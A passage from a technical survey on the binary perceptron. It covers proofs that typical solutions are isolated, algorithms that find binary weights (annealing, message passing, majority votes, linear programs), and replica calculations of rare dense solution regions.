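A short estimate explains the isolation without the replica method. Suppose we flip k of the N weights of a solution w to get w′. For one pattern, let U be the sum of weight times input over the unchanged weights, and let V be the same sum over the other k weights before the flip. The response, multiplied by √N, is U + V for w and U − V for w′. In the ABP, w′ violates a constraint that w satisfies only if these two numbers are on opposite sides of κ√N, which requires U to be within |V| of κ√N. Since V is typically of size √k and U is spread over a range of size √N, this happens with probability of order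 √(k/N).

The flipped vector has to satisfy all αN constraints. For some constant c, the probability that it does is about

(1 − c√(k/N))^(αN) ≈ exp(−cα√(kN)).

At most (eN/k)^k = exp(k·ln(eN/k)) vectors lie at distance k. With x = k/N, the expected number of surviving neighbours is exponentially small whenever √x·ln(e/x) < cα. The left side tends to zero with x, so for any positive α the inequality holds for all sufficiently small x.

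This argument depends on the square root. In 3-SAT, the chance that a clause contains any of k flipped variables is proportional to k/N rather than √(k/N). The flipped assignment then remains a solution with probability around e^(−ck), while the number of candidates contains the larger factor e^(k·ln(N/k)), so there are many solutions close by. In a planted formula with 4.2 clauses per variable, flipping one variable breaks 1.8 clauses on average, and about one variable in six can be flipped without breaking any. Gong and Li add that in sparse problems a positive fraction of the variables appear in no constraint, so every cluster contains exponentially many solutions.

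In the perceptron, flipping one weight changes every response slightly. Most constraints stay satisfied, but around √N of them are so close to the threshold that the flip breaks each with a probability that doesn't shrink as N grows. In a zero-margin network of 10,000 weights and 5,000 patterns, one flip breaks about 32 constraints on average. The chance that it breaks none is about 1.4 × 10^(−14), so it is very unlikely that any of the 10,000 possible flips leaves every constraint satisfied.

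### A worked count around a teacher

The estimate becomes an exact formula when the labels come from a teacher and the margin is zero. A student that differs from the teacher in a fraction x of the weights has overlap 1 − 2x with it, so the two disagree on a random input with probability arccos(1 − 2x)/π. The number of students at that distance is about e^(N·H(x)), where

H(x) = −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x).

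Each fits all αN labels with probability (1 − arccos(1 − 2x)/π)^(αN). Apart from factors that grow or shrink more slowly than exponentially, the expected number of fitting students is therefore

exp N[H(x) + α ln(1 − arccos(1 − 2x)/π)].

The same exponent appears, shifted by a constant, in the average pair count of Huang and colleagues. At α = 0.5 its two parts are:

| Fraction flipped, x | H(x) | 0.5 ln(1 − arccos(1 − 2x)/π) | Exponent |
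|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.00430 | −0.00717 | −0.00287 |
| 0.001 | 0.00791 | −0.01017 | −0.00226 |
| 0.002 | 0.01443 | −0.01445 | −0.00002 |
| 0.003 | 0.02042 | −0.01775 | +0.00267 |

The exponent crosses zero at x ≈ 0.00201, so with high probability a teacher with a million weights has no other fitting vector within about 2,000 flips. The crossing point depends strongly on the density: it is about 0.00003 at α = 0.1 and 0.008 at α = 0.8. As with any first-moment count, a positive exponent beyond the crossing does not prove that neighbours exist.

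These distances are so short that small networks may not show the isolation. With 1,000 weights and 500 examples, the expected number of fitting vectors is 0.04 at one flip from the teacher, 0.27 at two and 3.2 at three. At α = 0.1, a network needs more than 30,000 weights for even one flip to fall inside the isolated range. Huang and colleagues also pointed out that solutions need not be strictly isolated at finite N, and used this to explain why local search works on small instances.

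The conclusion from this count holds for typical solutions of the teacher-student problem as well as for the teacher. Given only the examples, the teacher is equally likely to be any of the vectors that fit them, so it is a typical solution.

The storage problem needs a further argument because its instances are generated without a planted solution. Planting a solution weights each instance by its number of solutions Z, so planted instances tend to have unusually many solutions. A property of planted instances carries over to ordinary ones only if Z is usually not much smaller than its average E[Z].

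### Proofs for the symmetric model

In the SBP, Z does stay close to its average. Aubin and colleagues conjectured that the SBP has frozen 1RSB from the shape of the pair-counting function, without using replicas. Perkins and Xu then proved in three steps that typical solutions are isolated, still under the unproved assumption about that function.

They first counted neighbours around a planted solution, as above. The probability that another solution differs from it in less than a certain positive fraction of the weights is at most exp(−c√N). They then bounded the number of solutions, Z, by adding the constraints one at a time. Each new constraint keeps a fraction of the current solutions that is close to p, the probability that a single vector satisfies it. As long as most pairs of remaining solutions are nearly orthogonal, the relative error in this fraction is about 1/√N, up to logarithmic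 factors. These errors have no preferred direction, so they largely cancel over the αN constraints, and Z differs from E[Z] by at most a factor of N^C for some constant C. Any event whose probability in the planted model is smaller than every power of 1/N is therefore also unlikely for a typical solution in the original model. The bound exp(−c√N) is small enough for this, so typical solutions are isolated.

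Abbe and colleagues, who removed the assumption, also showed that Z/E[Z] converges to a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm becomes Gaussian. Each constraint creates a tiny correlation between every pair of weights. They accounted for all of the variation in Z that remains in the limit by adding up products of pattern entries around closed loops. At κ = 1 and α = 1, the median of Z is about 95 per cent of its mean by their formula, and a change of one standard deviation in log Z multiplies or divides Z by about 1.4. This variation is tiny for a quantity whose mean is around 10^135 at N = 1,000.

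An event is therefore unlikely in the planted model exactly when it is unlikely in the original one, a relation called contiguity. Since the planted solution is isolated, typical solutions in the original model are isolated too, at every positive density below capacity.

Neither proof extends to the ABP, where Z is expected to be exponentially smaller than its average at every density. Planted ABP instances are also easy to recognise from the sum of the patterns, each multiplied by its label. Planting biases every term towards the teacher. At zero margin, this multiplies the squared length of the sum by about 1 + 2α/π compared with an instance with random labels, an increase of 32 per cent at α = 0.5.

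### A proof that covers both models

In October 2026, Gong and Li proved isolation for the ABP at every margin, and reproved it for the SBP, without comparing Z with its average. They bound the expected fraction of solutions that have another solution within distance r. This fraction is at most the number of ordered pairs of solutions within that distance, divided by Z. For each pair σ, τ, they therefore need the average of 1/Z over instances in which both vectors are solutions. This is difficult because 1/Z depends on the same constraints that determine whether σ and τ are solutions.

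The first step is to draw the number of constraints from a Poisson distribution with mean M. Each constraint permits some sign vectors and excludes the rest, so we can sort the constraints by the set they permit. The counts of the different kinds are then independent, whereas with a fixed total, a larger count of one kind would leave fewer constraints for the others. Conditioning on σ being a solution therefore sets the counts of the kinds that exclude σ to zero and doesn't change the distribution of the other counts.

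The second step uses the FKG inequality, named after Fortuin, Kasteleyn and Ginibre. If one quantity can only rise and another can only fall as independent variables increase, the average of their product is at most the product of their averages. An extra constraint can only remove solutions. It can raise 1/Z but never lower it, and it can eliminate τ but never restore it. Once σ is known to be a solution, the inequality therefore gives

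average of [1/Z, counted only if τ is a solution] ≤ P(τ is a solution) × average of 1/Z.

The probability on the right is exp(−M·b), where b is the chance that a single constraint permits σ but excludes τ. For close vectors b is typically of order √(k/N), as in the estimate above. The unknown Z then drops out, because counting 1/Z once for each solution gives 1, or 0 if there are none. Returning to exactly M constraints costs a factor of at most 3√M, since a Poisson variable with mean M equals M with probability at least 1/(3√M). What remains is the neighbour count from before:

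3√M × the sum over k from 1 to r of (number of vectors at distance k) × exp(−c√(kN)).

For r = δN with δ small enough, every term is exponentially small in √N. The theorem is that, with probability at least 1 − exp(−c√N), all but a fraction exp(−c√N) of the solutions have no other solution within δN flips. The constants δ and c depend on the density and the type of constraint. The pattern entries can be any independent random variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and the set of permitted responses needs only one boundary point with permitted values on one side and forbidden values on the other. The theorem also doesn't require knowing the capacity.

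The bound on the exceptional fraction is probably about the right size. It comes from single flips, because about √N constraints are nearly tight and flipping one weight of a solution therefore gives another solution with probability around exp(−c√N). The bound is stronger at longer distances. For any fixed θ between 0 and δ, only an exponentially small fraction of solutions have another solution between θN and δN flips away.

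An earlier version of the paper covered only the ABP with Gaussian patterns. OpenAI's GPT-6 proposed combining a Poisson number of constraints with the FKG inequality, and Gong and Li then saw that this approach extended to general constraints.

### A clustering threshold of zero

By these theorems, the clustering threshold of both perceptrons is zero. Huang and colleagues compared the perceptron's "hard" constraints with those of locked problems, but solutions of locked problems are isolated in a different way. The constraints of a locked problem rule out close neighbours for every solution, but the distance to the nearest other solution is proportional to N only above a positive density. Below that density, solutions are expected to be about ln N flips apart.

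Flipping one weight of a perceptron breaks only constraints that were already close to their threshold. A typical solution has around √N of these by chance, but a solution need not have any. If all its responses clear the threshold by a fixed amount, it remains a solution after a few flips. Gong and Li's theorem also allows exponentially many solutions with close neighbours. If there are e^(sN) solutions in total, a fraction exp(−c√N) of them is still exp(sN − c√N) solutions.

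## Algorithms that find binary weights, in experiments and in theorems

Some algorithms find binary weights that fit random labels at zero margin up to almost nine tenths of the capacity, and some are proven to work at lower densities. They succeed even though almost all solutions of the binary perceptron are isolated at every positive density, which ought to make solutions hard to find. *Online Algorithms Cannot Find Isolated Perceptron Solutions* (2026) points out that an algorithm has no apparent way to make partial progress towards a solution with no other solution nearby. Searches that flip one weight at a time do fail in large networks, much as this reasoning suggests.

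Finding binary weights for an arbitrary list of patterns is NP-complete. That result concerns the hardest lists, so it doesn't rule out an efficient algorithm for random lists, which may be much easier.

### Flipping one weight at a time

Simulated annealing carries over directly from k-SAT. The number of misclassified patterns replaces the number of violated clauses, and each proposed move flips one weight. On small networks, long annealing runs give an estimate of the capacity close to 0.833. For large networks, the physicist Heinz Horner predicted in 1992, from a theory of the search dynamics, that learning takes time exponential in N. If the cooling schedule has only polynomial length, the density that annealing can handle shrinks to zero as N grows. Later Monte Carlo simulations were consistent with this. Horner (1993), in *Dynamics of learning and generalization in perceptrons with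 constraints*, compared the theory with replica calculations and annealing runs. He pointed out that the dynamics, unlike the replica calculation, gives information about how well a polynomial-time algorithm does when it cannot find the best weights.

Typical solutions are isolated because, in a large network, flipping one weight breaks dozens of the constraints they satisfy. A typical vector with three or four errors is in nearly the same position, since a flip can repair at most those few errors and causes errors on dozens of other patterns. Most such vectors are therefore local minima, and annealing has to accept many new errors to leave them. Fontanari and Köberle (1990), in *Landscape statistics of the binary perceptron*, studied this landscape using annealing, random walks and exhaustive search, and found that the number of local minima grows exponentially with the size of the network.

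Another kind of local search never accepts an error. In *Learning by random walks in the weight space of the Ising perceptron* (2010), the patterns arrive one at a time, and a walker moves among the weight vectors that fit the first m patterns until it reaches one that also fits pattern m + 1. The inputs are ±1 and N is odd, so the sum of weight times input is odd, and flipping a weight changes it by 2. A single flip can therefore cause an error only on patterns whose sum is exactly 1. The walker picks at random among the weights whose flip causes no such error, or in another version flips two weights together. *Combined local search strategy for learning in networks of binary synapses* (2011) adds several walkers searching in parallel. Such walks solve many instances of moderate size, but the density they reach falls as N grows. They also pass only through solutions that have close neighbours,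 which are a vanishing fraction of all solutions in a large network.

### Reinforced belief propagation

Message passing was the first approach to work well in large networks. In 2006, Braunstein and Zecchina's *Learning by message-passing in networks of discrete synapses* described a method that stored a number of patterns proportional to N, in networks of up to a million weights. They wrote that no previously known algorithm could store more than a logarithmic number of patterns without taking exponential time, but Jeong Han Kim and James Roche had proved a guarantee at a small positive density in 1998.

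The method starts from belief propagation. For every weight it keeps an estimate mᵢ of the weight's average over all solutions, a number between −1 and 1. Each round has three steps:

1. For each pattern, the current estimates give a mean response a and a variance 1 − b, where b is the average of mᵢ² over the weights.
2. The pattern then exerts a push on every weight. If φ and Φ are the density and distribution function of a standard Gaussian variable and s = √(1 − b), the size of the push is φ(a/s) / (s·Φ(a/s)).
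3. Each weight adds up the pushes, each multiplied by that weight's input in the pattern and divided by √N. The total is the weight's field hᵢ, and its new estimate is tanh(hᵢ).

When s = 1, the push is 0.06 for a pattern with a mean response of 2, 0.80 for one at the threshold and 2.37 for one with a mean response of −2. Patterns with lower mean responses therefore have more influence. When the full equations compute the estimates for a pattern, they leave out that pattern's own push so that it doesn't feed back on itself.

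On a network of 3,465 weights, the entropy from these equations agreed with the replica curve. At densities where there are many solutions, however, the solutions disagree on many of the weights, so most of the estimated averages are well inside the interval from −1 to 1 and do not form a solution themselves.

Braunstein and Zecchina therefore added reinforcement. At round t, each weight's new field also includes its previous field with probability 1 − γ₀ᵗ, which rises from zero towards 1. The first rounds are therefore ordinary belief propagation, and later the fields build on themselves until every estimate is close to −1 or 1. The program then takes the signs of the estimates as the weights. With γ₀ = 0.99, the chance of reinforcement is about 63 per cent after 100 rounds. With γ₀ closer to 1, the estimates settle more slowly and the algorithm succeeds at higher densities, with a running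 time roughly proportional to 1/(1 − γ₀). The typical total time grows roughly as N² log N, only slightly faster than the size of the pattern list.

Baldassi and Braunstein (2015), in *A Max-Sum algorithm for training discrete neural networks*, estimate from extensive simulations on up to a million weights that reinforced belief propagation reaches a maximum density of about 0.74. Small network size cannot explain these successes, because in a network of a million weights, typical solutions are already isolated from other solutions by about 2,000 flips at a density of 0.5. Unlike annealing, which has to step from one nearly correct vector to the next, reinforced belief propagation keeps graded preferences for all the weights and commits to signs only gradually.

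### Integer counters in place of messages

In *Efficient supervised learning in networks with binary synapses* (2007), Baldassi, Braunstein and colleagues reduced the method to a rule simple enough for a biological synapse. Each weight is the sign of a hidden counter, which is an odd integer. The rule processes one pattern at a time and revisits each many times. As in the random walks, inputs are ±1 and each pattern is multiplied by its label, so the sum I of weight times input should be positive.

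- If I is 3 or more, nothing changes.
- If I is −1 or less, the pattern is misclassified, and every counter moves by 2 in the direction of its input. A weight flips only if its counter was at 1 or −1 and moves across zero.
- If I is exactly 1, the pattern is barely correct. With probability p, the counters of the weights that contribute to the correct answer move by 2 away from zero. No weight flips, but these weights become harder to flip later.

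Without the last rule (p = 0), this is the ordinary perceptron rule with the weights reduced to their signs, and its learning time grew exponentially with N at every density Baldassi and colleagues tried. With p = 1, the rule works up to a density of about 0.3 and is very fast. It learned 38,400 patterns with 128,001 weights after about 35 presentations of each pattern. The version with p = 0.3, called SBPI (stochastic belief-propagation-inspired), reached about 0.65, and at densities up to 0.6 the number of presentations per pattern grew more slowly than N. Limiting the counters to about √N possible values and setting p = 0.4 raised the reachable density to almost 0.7. Without this limit, some counters may drift so far from zero that their weights can no longer change when necessary.

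Adding a rule that never immediately flips a weight therefore makes learning fast rather than exponentially slow. The rule protects patterns that a single flip could cause the network to misclassify, and such flips are what make annealing fail. Later calculations of rare regions where many solutions lie close together offered an explanation of why such methods succeed.

### Reinforced max-sum and the estimate of 0.755

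Max-sum, which Baldassi and Braunstein introduced, compares best cases instead of averaging over solutions. Each weight has a favored sign and a number measuring how strongly that sign is favored. For each pattern, the algorithm first gives every weight its favored sign. If this classifies the pattern correctly with a margin, the pattern has no influence on the weights. Otherwise, some weights must be flipped, and flipping the least strongly favored signs first keeps the total penalty smallest. The pattern's influence on every other weight is then the penalty for the next flip in this order. Sorting the weights by strength lets the algorithm do this calculation in about N log N steps per pattern.

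Reinforcement again helps the algorithm settle on a single solution. At round t, it adds r·t times each weight's previous preference to that weight's new preference. With 1,001 weights and 100 samples at each density, the chance of success dropped at a density of about 0.75 when r was very small.

Baldassi and Braunstein also measured the largest r that still led to a solution in networks of 1,001 to 32,001 weights. It shrank as a power of N, so the number of rounds, which is proportional to 1/r, grows as a power of N. Their fit for densities of 0.6 and above gives the exponent as 0.063/(0.755 − α), which is 0.41 at α = 0.6, 1.15 at 0.7 and 4.2 at 0.74. The fitted exponent becomes infinite at α = 0.755 ± 0.004, which they took as the limit of the algorithm in large networks.

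This is an extrapolation from a fitted formula, and a different formula could give a different limit. The measurements do show that experiments with a fixed number of rounds would find a lower limit in larger networks, much as annealing on 4-SAT appears to reach a lower limit in quadratic time than in cubic time. *Binary perceptron computational gap* (2025) puts the limit suggested by the best available algorithms at about 0.75 to 0.77, and *Parametric RDT approach to computational gap of symmetric binary perceptron* (2026) repeats that range.

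### Majority votes with a guarantee

No one has proved that these message-passing methods work at such densities. Kim and Roche gave the earliest proved guarantee, for an algorithm that uses majority votes and works at densities below 0.005.

The M patterns can be written as the rows of a table, in which each column holds the inputs to one weight. Flipping patterns to make every label +1 reduces the task to choosing a sign for each column so that every row's total is positive. If the entries are ±1 and the algorithm gives a column the sign that makes most of its entries positive, the column adds √(2/(πM)) on average to each row's total. This is about 0.025 with 1,000 rows and 0.25 with 10.

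Kim and Roche's algorithm applies this vote in stages, changing the weights of the votes over time. Abbe, Li and Sly (2021), in *Binary perceptron*, describe a simpler variant. It first gives most of the columns arbitrary signs, which leaves the rows with ordinary Gaussian totals. All the rows then vote on the signs of a block of columns, which lifts nearly all of them well above the threshold. Next, only the rows that still lag vote on a smaller block, and so on. Lifting m rows by one unit of normalised response takes √(πmN/2) columns, so the blocks shrink quickly as the number of lagging rows falls. A final, stronger push lifts the last few rows, and the whole procedure takes time of order N².

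The first vote uses the most columns. Lifting every row by one unit takes about 9 per cent of the columns at a density of 0.005 and 40 per cent at 0.1. Abbe and colleagues proved that, for any margin, their variant works at some positive density. They also adapted it to the symmetric model, where a row's vote must move its total back towards zero.

### The best possible rule for signing columns in order

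The majority method assigns each column a sign using only the columns seen so far, and never changes a sign later. Jo and Lee call this an online algorithm and found the exact density at which every online algorithm stops working.

The argument first bounds how much one column can help. Fix any direction in the space of M rows before the column arrives. An algorithm gains the most along that direction by choosing the column's sign so that its component there is positive. The average gain is then the average absolute value of a Gaussian variable with variance 1/N, which is √(2/(πN)). Since this holds for every direction, the vector of average gains across all rows has length at most √(2/(πN)). After all N columns, the mean square of the upward drift per row is therefore at most 2/(πα).

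Spreading the budget evenly at α = 0.3 gives every row a constant drift of about 1.46, which isn't enough. The random part of each row's total ends as a standard Gaussian variable, so about 7 per cent of the rows would still finish below zero. A good strategy gives a larger drift to rows that fall behind and a smaller one to rows that are ahead.

In the limit of large N, a typical row follows a Brownian motion B, which is a continuous random walk, plus the accumulated drift u. Jo and Lee define E as the smallest possible bound on the mean of u² at any time, among all strategies that guarantee

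B₁ + ∫₀¹ u_t dt ≥ κ.

The drift u_t may depend on everything that has happened to the row up to time t. The budget covers this cost exactly when 2/(πα) exceeds E, so the online threshold is

α_on = 2/(πE).

Above this threshold, a successful algorithm would give a strategy better than the optimal one, which is impossible. The proof follows a randomly chosen row and shows that its drift becomes a valid strategy in the limit. Below the threshold, which is the harder case, the algorithm has to extend a good strategy for a typical row so that every row succeeds at once. Jo and Lee reserve a final block of columns for this. At the start of the block, every row that is still short gets a steady drift large enough to make up its shortfall, plus a further drift that keeps random fluctuations within bounds. The number of arithmetic operations is proportional to MN, the number of entries in the table.

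The exact value of E at zero margin is unknown. A simple explicit strategy shows that E is at most 8, which gives a density of 0.0796, about 16 times Kim and Roche's. Computer-assisted proofs narrow E to between 1.73639 and 1.944. Online algorithms therefore provably find solutions at every density below 0.32747, and none succeeds with high probability above 0.36664, so the online threshold lies between these two densities.

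The upper limit comes only from the order in which the columns arrive, so it holds even for algorithms with unlimited computing power. No refinement of majority voting in this form can exceed it. The limit doesn't apply to SBPI. Baldassi and colleagues also call their rules "on-line", but those rules process one row at a time, return to the same rows repeatedly and can reverse a weight at any point.

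### A linear program followed by a random walk

Linear programming uses the whole table before fixing any sign. *Discrepancy Algorithms for the Binary Perceptron* (Li, Schramm and Zhou, 2024) lets each weight take any value from −1 to 1 and requires every response to exceed the target margin by a fixed surplus. Among all vectors that meet these conditions, a linear program finds, in polynomial time, the one that goes furthest in a random direction.

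Most weights in the optimum are already −1 or 1. The optimum is a corner of the allowed region, and at a corner in N dimensions at least N constraints hold with equality. At most αN of these can come from patterns, so at least (1 − α)N must come from weights equal to −1 or 1. At a density of α = 0.1, this accounts for at least 90 per cent of the weights.

A random walk then rounds the remaining weights. Shachar Lovett and Raghu Meka designed it for discrepancy problems, which are balancing tasks like the symmetric perceptron. The walk takes tiny Gaussian steps in the weights that are still free. When a weight gets very close to −1 or 1, or a pattern has lost as much margin as it is allowed to, the walk stops moving in that direction and continues in the others. Each pass fixes a large share of the free weights, and repeated passes fix them all. The surplus margin is large enough to cover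 the margin lost in these passes.

At zero margin, Li and colleagues proved that this works up to a density of 0.1, using a sharper estimate for the rounding stage than their general estimate. This was the highest density proved until Jo and Lee's result.

### Repeating the linear program

Li and colleagues could analyse only one linear program, because its answer depends on the patterns. Given that answer, the patterns no longer behave like fresh Gaussian draws, so the usual methods for analysing linear programs with Gaussian data don't apply directly to the next one. *State Evolution and Universality of Iterated Linear Programs for the Binary Perceptron* (Zhang and Li, 2026) solves this problem.

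Their algorithm solves a sequence of linear programs on the same patterns. In each round, it draws a new random direction and finds the allowed vector that extends furthest in that direction. It then permanently freezes every weight that has reached −1 or 1. (This freezing is unrelated to the frozen variables in clusters.) The next round requires a slightly smaller margin, so every pattern has some slack again and the free weights can move in any direction. After a fixed number of rounds, the Lovett–Meka walk rounds the remaining weights.

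Zhang and Li's first theorem describes every round exactly in the limit of large N. They worked out how the earlier answers change the distribution of the patterns and showed that this distribution stays close enough to Gaussian for the standard comparison methods to work again. The result is a state-evolution recursion, a deterministic calculation that tracks the distributions of the weights and the responses from round to round. In each round, a free weight's new value is the sum of a Gaussian variable and a combination of quantities from its own history, scaled and cut off at −1 and 1. Weights that reach the cut-off freeze. A pattern's response is also a Gaussian variable plus a contribution from its history, raised to the required margin if the sum is below that margin.

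In this limit, the number of patterns exactly at the margin equals the number of free weights. At α = 0.60, the recursion freezes 54.3 per cent of the weights in the first round, so about 76 per cent of the patterns are exactly at the margin. A second theorem shows that the same recursion holds for many other pattern distributions, including random ±1 inputs.

The third theorem uses the recursion to give a condition for success. If the margin left after the last linear program exceeds the margin needed for rounding, the complete algorithm finds a solution with high probability in polynomial time. The margin needed depends on the fraction q of weights that are still free. By Zhang and Li's formula, it is about 5.5 when a tenth of the weights are free, far more than any surplus available at this density, and about 0.026 when one in a million is free. The linear programs therefore have to fix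 nearly all the weights before rounding begins.

Zhang and Li then evaluated the recursion numerically at α = 0.60 and zero margin. They started at a margin of 0.589, just below the limit at which the first linear program has an answer, and lowered it gradually. They represented each distribution by a large random sample of points. Three runs with different random seeds all met the condition for success at round 119. By then the margin was 0.0351 and the free fraction was between 0.91 and 1.16 in a million, below the stopping rule's threshold of about 1.73 in a million.

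The three theorems are proved, but the claim that their condition holds at 0.60 rests on a numerical calculation without rigorous error bounds. Zhang and Li therefore give 0.327 as the best guarantee so far. The three runs agree with one another, but the calculation has to track the free fraction as it falls by six orders of magnitude, and the final values differ by a factor of about 1.3.

They also ran the linear programs on networks with 1,024 weights and 614 patterns. In one of three attempts, the first program had no solution, which is not very surprising because the starting margin was so close to its limit. In the other two, an average of 55.1, 62.6 and 66.4 per cent of the weights had frozen after rounds one, two and three, compared with 54.3, 60.1 and 63.8 per cent in the recursion. All the weights had frozen by round 120 in one run and round 109 in the other, so the random walk wasn't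 needed. Taking the signs of the unfinished weights already gave a solution at rounds 44 and 40, respectively. These runs support the recursion in its early rounds, but a network of this size is too small to test it down to a free fraction of one in a million.

### Densities and margins

The table places these results between the clustering threshold and the capacity, for random labels at zero margin.

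| Density | Method or limit | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Clustering threshold | Theorem |
| 0 | Single-flip annealing in polynomial time, as N grows | Dynamical theory and simulations |
| 0.005 | Kim and Roche's majority votes | Theorem |
| 0.1 | One linear program and a random walk (Li and colleagues) | Theorem |
| about 0.3 | Counter rule with p = 1 (Baldassi and colleagues) | Experiments, up to 128,001 weights |
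| 0.327 | Signing columns in order (Jo and Lee) | Computer-assisted theorem |
| 0.367 | No online algorithm succeeds above this | Computer-assisted theorem |
| 0.60 | Iterated linear programs (Zhang and Li) | Theorem with a condition checked numerically |
| 0.65 to almost 0.7 | SBPI (Baldassi and colleagues) | Experiments |
| about 0.74 | Reinforced belief propagation (Braunstein and Zecchina) | Experiments, up to a million weights |
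| 0.755 | Reinforced max-sum (Baldassi and Braunstein) | Extrapolation from 1,001 to 32,001 weights |
| 0.833 | Capacity | Computer-assisted theorem |

None of these results shows that algorithms find typical solutions. Gong and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the solution Kim and Roche's algorithm finds is not isolated.

The gap between the density algorithms reach and the capacity also depends strongly on the margin. For a large positive margin κ, each row needs a lift of about κ, which is much larger than its random fluctuations. A nearly constant drift then suffices, E is close to κ², and the online threshold is close to 2/(πκ²). The capacity has the same leading term, so there is no gap to first order. Li and colleagues obtained the same density with their linear program and random walk.

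When the margin κ is large and negative, each constraint rules out only a small fraction Φ(κ) of all weight vectors, and the capacity is about ln 2/Φ(κ). The online threshold and the best guarantee for any polynomial-time algorithm are both of order 1/(κ²Φ(κ)), smaller than the capacity by a factor of order κ². Yet the clustering threshold is zero at every margin, whether algorithms come close to the capacity there or the known ones fall far short of it.

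## Calculations of rare dense regions of solutions

Successful algorithms find atypical solutions. Typical solutions are isolated, so a walk that moves only between solutions cannot leave them. In *Subdominant Dense Clusters Allow for Simple Learning and High Computational Performance*, Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues (2015) started such walks from solutions found by heuristic solvers such as SBPI, the counter rule. The walks reached solutions that differed from the starting point in a positive fraction of the weights, and the estimated number of solutions at those distances grew exponentially with N.

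They also used belief propagation to count the solutions at each distance from an SBPI solution, in a network of 10,001 weights at a density of 0.4. The counts were higher than the replica prediction for a typical solution at every distance they plotted. A control experiment with a teacher, which is itself a typical solution, showed that the method doesn't simply overcount. The counts around the teacher matched the prediction for typical solutions, but those around an SBPI solution to the same kind of problem did not.

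Baldassi and his co-authors concluded that solvers find exponentially rare solutions in regions dense with other solutions. A count that weights every solution equally misses these regions because isolated solutions outnumber the solutions in them.

### Weighting solutions by their neighbours

Let 𝒩(w, d) be the number of solutions that differ from w in a fraction d of the weights. The local entropy around w is

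S(w, d) = (1/N) ln 𝒩(w, d).

To bring out the crowded regions, Baldassi and his co-authors gave each solution w the weight

𝒩(w, d)^y = exp(y·N·S(w, d)),

where y sets how strongly neighbours count. As y goes to 0, all solutions have equal weight and the calculation reduces to the Franz–Parisi potential of Huang and Kabashima. At y = 1 it is essentially the pair count of Huang, Wong and Kabashima. Larger values of y favour crowded solutions.

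Suppose, with invented numbers, that an instance has e^(0.30N) ordinary solutions with e^(0.01N) neighbours each at distance d, and e^(0.05N) crowded solutions with e^(0.10N) neighbours each. For large N, the crowded solutions are a negligible fraction of a uniform count. If each solution is instead weighted by its number of neighbours raised to the power y, the two groups contribute e^((0.30 + 0.01y)N) and e^((0.05 + 0.10y)N), so the crowded group dominates once y exceeds about 2.8.

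If y is a whole number, 𝒩(w, d)^y is the number of ways to choose y solutions at distance d from w, with repeats allowed. The weighted sum over w therefore counts groups of one central vector and y solutions around it. Physicists call these solutions coupled replicas because they are copies of the same network that must stay near a common centre.

Baldassi and his co-authors evaluated the weighted sum with the simplest, replica-symmetric form of the replica method. At every density below capacity, they found that the local entropy around the best-placed solutions is positive over a range of short distances. Close to d = 0, this entropy nearly equals H(d), its value when there are no patterns and every vector is a solution. Almost every vector very close to these solutions is therefore also a solution. This dense core shrinks as the density rises and vanishes at capacity.

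The external entropy, which was 0.05 in the invented example, is the entropy per weight of the central solutions that dominate the sum. It cannot be negative, but the replica-symmetric formulas give a negative value at every density and distance once y is large enough. The letter therefore uses the value of y at which the external entropy is zero. The most crowded solutions correspond to infinite y, so the reported local entropies are probably too low.

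### The breakup near 0.77

For the asymmetric model at zero margin and densities up to 0.77, the local entropy rises steadily with distance until it joins the entropy of typical solutions. At 0.78 the curve falls over part of its range, and at 0.79 it has a gap where the equations have no solution. Baldassi and his co-authors put the transition at α_U ≈ 0.77. They speculated that below this density the dense cores belong to one huge connected structure, which breaks into separate pieces above it, leaving the cores isolated and hard to find.

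The formulas are inconsistent where the change occurs. At the edges of the falling part of the curve, the solutions around a centre are as close to one another as they are to the centre. Any of these exponentially many solutions could then serve as the centre, which contradicts the calculation's assumption of zero external entropy. A correct treatment of this range needs further replica symmetry breaking, so the curves are more reliable for locating where the simple description fails than for showing what replaces it.

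*Local entropy as a measure for sampling solutions in Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Baldassi, Ingrosso and colleagues, 2015) presented a second calculation, which no longer required the central vector to be a solution. Without this requirement, the replica-symmetric formulas wrongly predicted positive local entropy even above capacity. Adding one step of replica symmetry breaking and taking y to infinity removed that error and again gave a transition at about 0.77. The external entropy was much closer to zero but still negative at all densities, so this too is an approximation. *Rare dense solutions clusters in asymmetric binary perceptrons* (2025) checked the transition without replicas, by applying lifted random duality theory to the local entropy, and placed the breakdown between 0.77 and 0.78.

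This is slightly above the densities of about 0.74 to 0.755 that the best message-passing solvers reach. The second calculation may explain the small difference. An algorithm that looks for dense regions usually controls the distance indirectly, through the strength γ of an attraction towards the centre. Up to a density of about 0.75, raising γ moves the search smoothly through every distance. Between 0.75 and 0.77, the equations still have a solution at every distance, but the search cannot reach some of those distances with any value of γ.

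### Annealing with coupled replicas

If crowded regions make search possible, an algorithm that fails should improve when something steers it towards them. Baldassi, Borgs and colleagues (2016), in *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Learning Neural Networks*, tested this with simulated annealing, which takes exponential time when it runs in the usual way. They annealed y copies of the network together. The copies faced the same patterns, and the probability of a set of copies w¹, …, w^y around a centre w* was proportional to

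exp(−β·Σ E(w^a) − γ·Σ dist(w*, w^a)),

where both sums run over the copies. E is the total number of flips needed to correct the misclassified patterns, taking each pattern separately, and β is the inverse temperature. Summing over all possible centres leaves only the copies, which attract one another.

At each step, the algorithm picks a copy at random and then a weight to flip, preferring flips that bring the copies closer together. It accepts or rejects the flip by the usual annealing rule. During the run, the temperature falls and γ rises, so the copies first explore a wide area and then close in on a small one. The attraction favours dense regions because several different copies can fit there at once, which is impossible at an isolated solution.

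The comparison used three copies at a density of 0.3, with ten instances of each size. Without the attraction, the copies are three independent annealing runs, and the number of steps grew exponentially with N. With the attraction, the number grew as about 0.13·N^1.7. At 6,401 weights, the fitted curves give around 400,000 steps for the coupled copies and 3 billion for the independent ones, which solved none of the instances of that size in a reasonable time. Only the coupling changed, so the difference is good evidence that steering towards crowded regions makes the search feasible at this density.

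Another algorithm, entropy-driven Monte Carlo, maximises the local entropy directly. It follows from a version of the 2015 calculation that does not require the centre to be a solution. In that version, the probability that the best-placed centre misclassifies a pattern falls exponentially as the distance shrinks, so a search that maximises the local entropy at shorter and shorter distances should end at a solution without ever checking for errors. Each step flips one weight of the centre, estimates the new local entropy by belief propagation, and keeps the flip only if the estimate rises.

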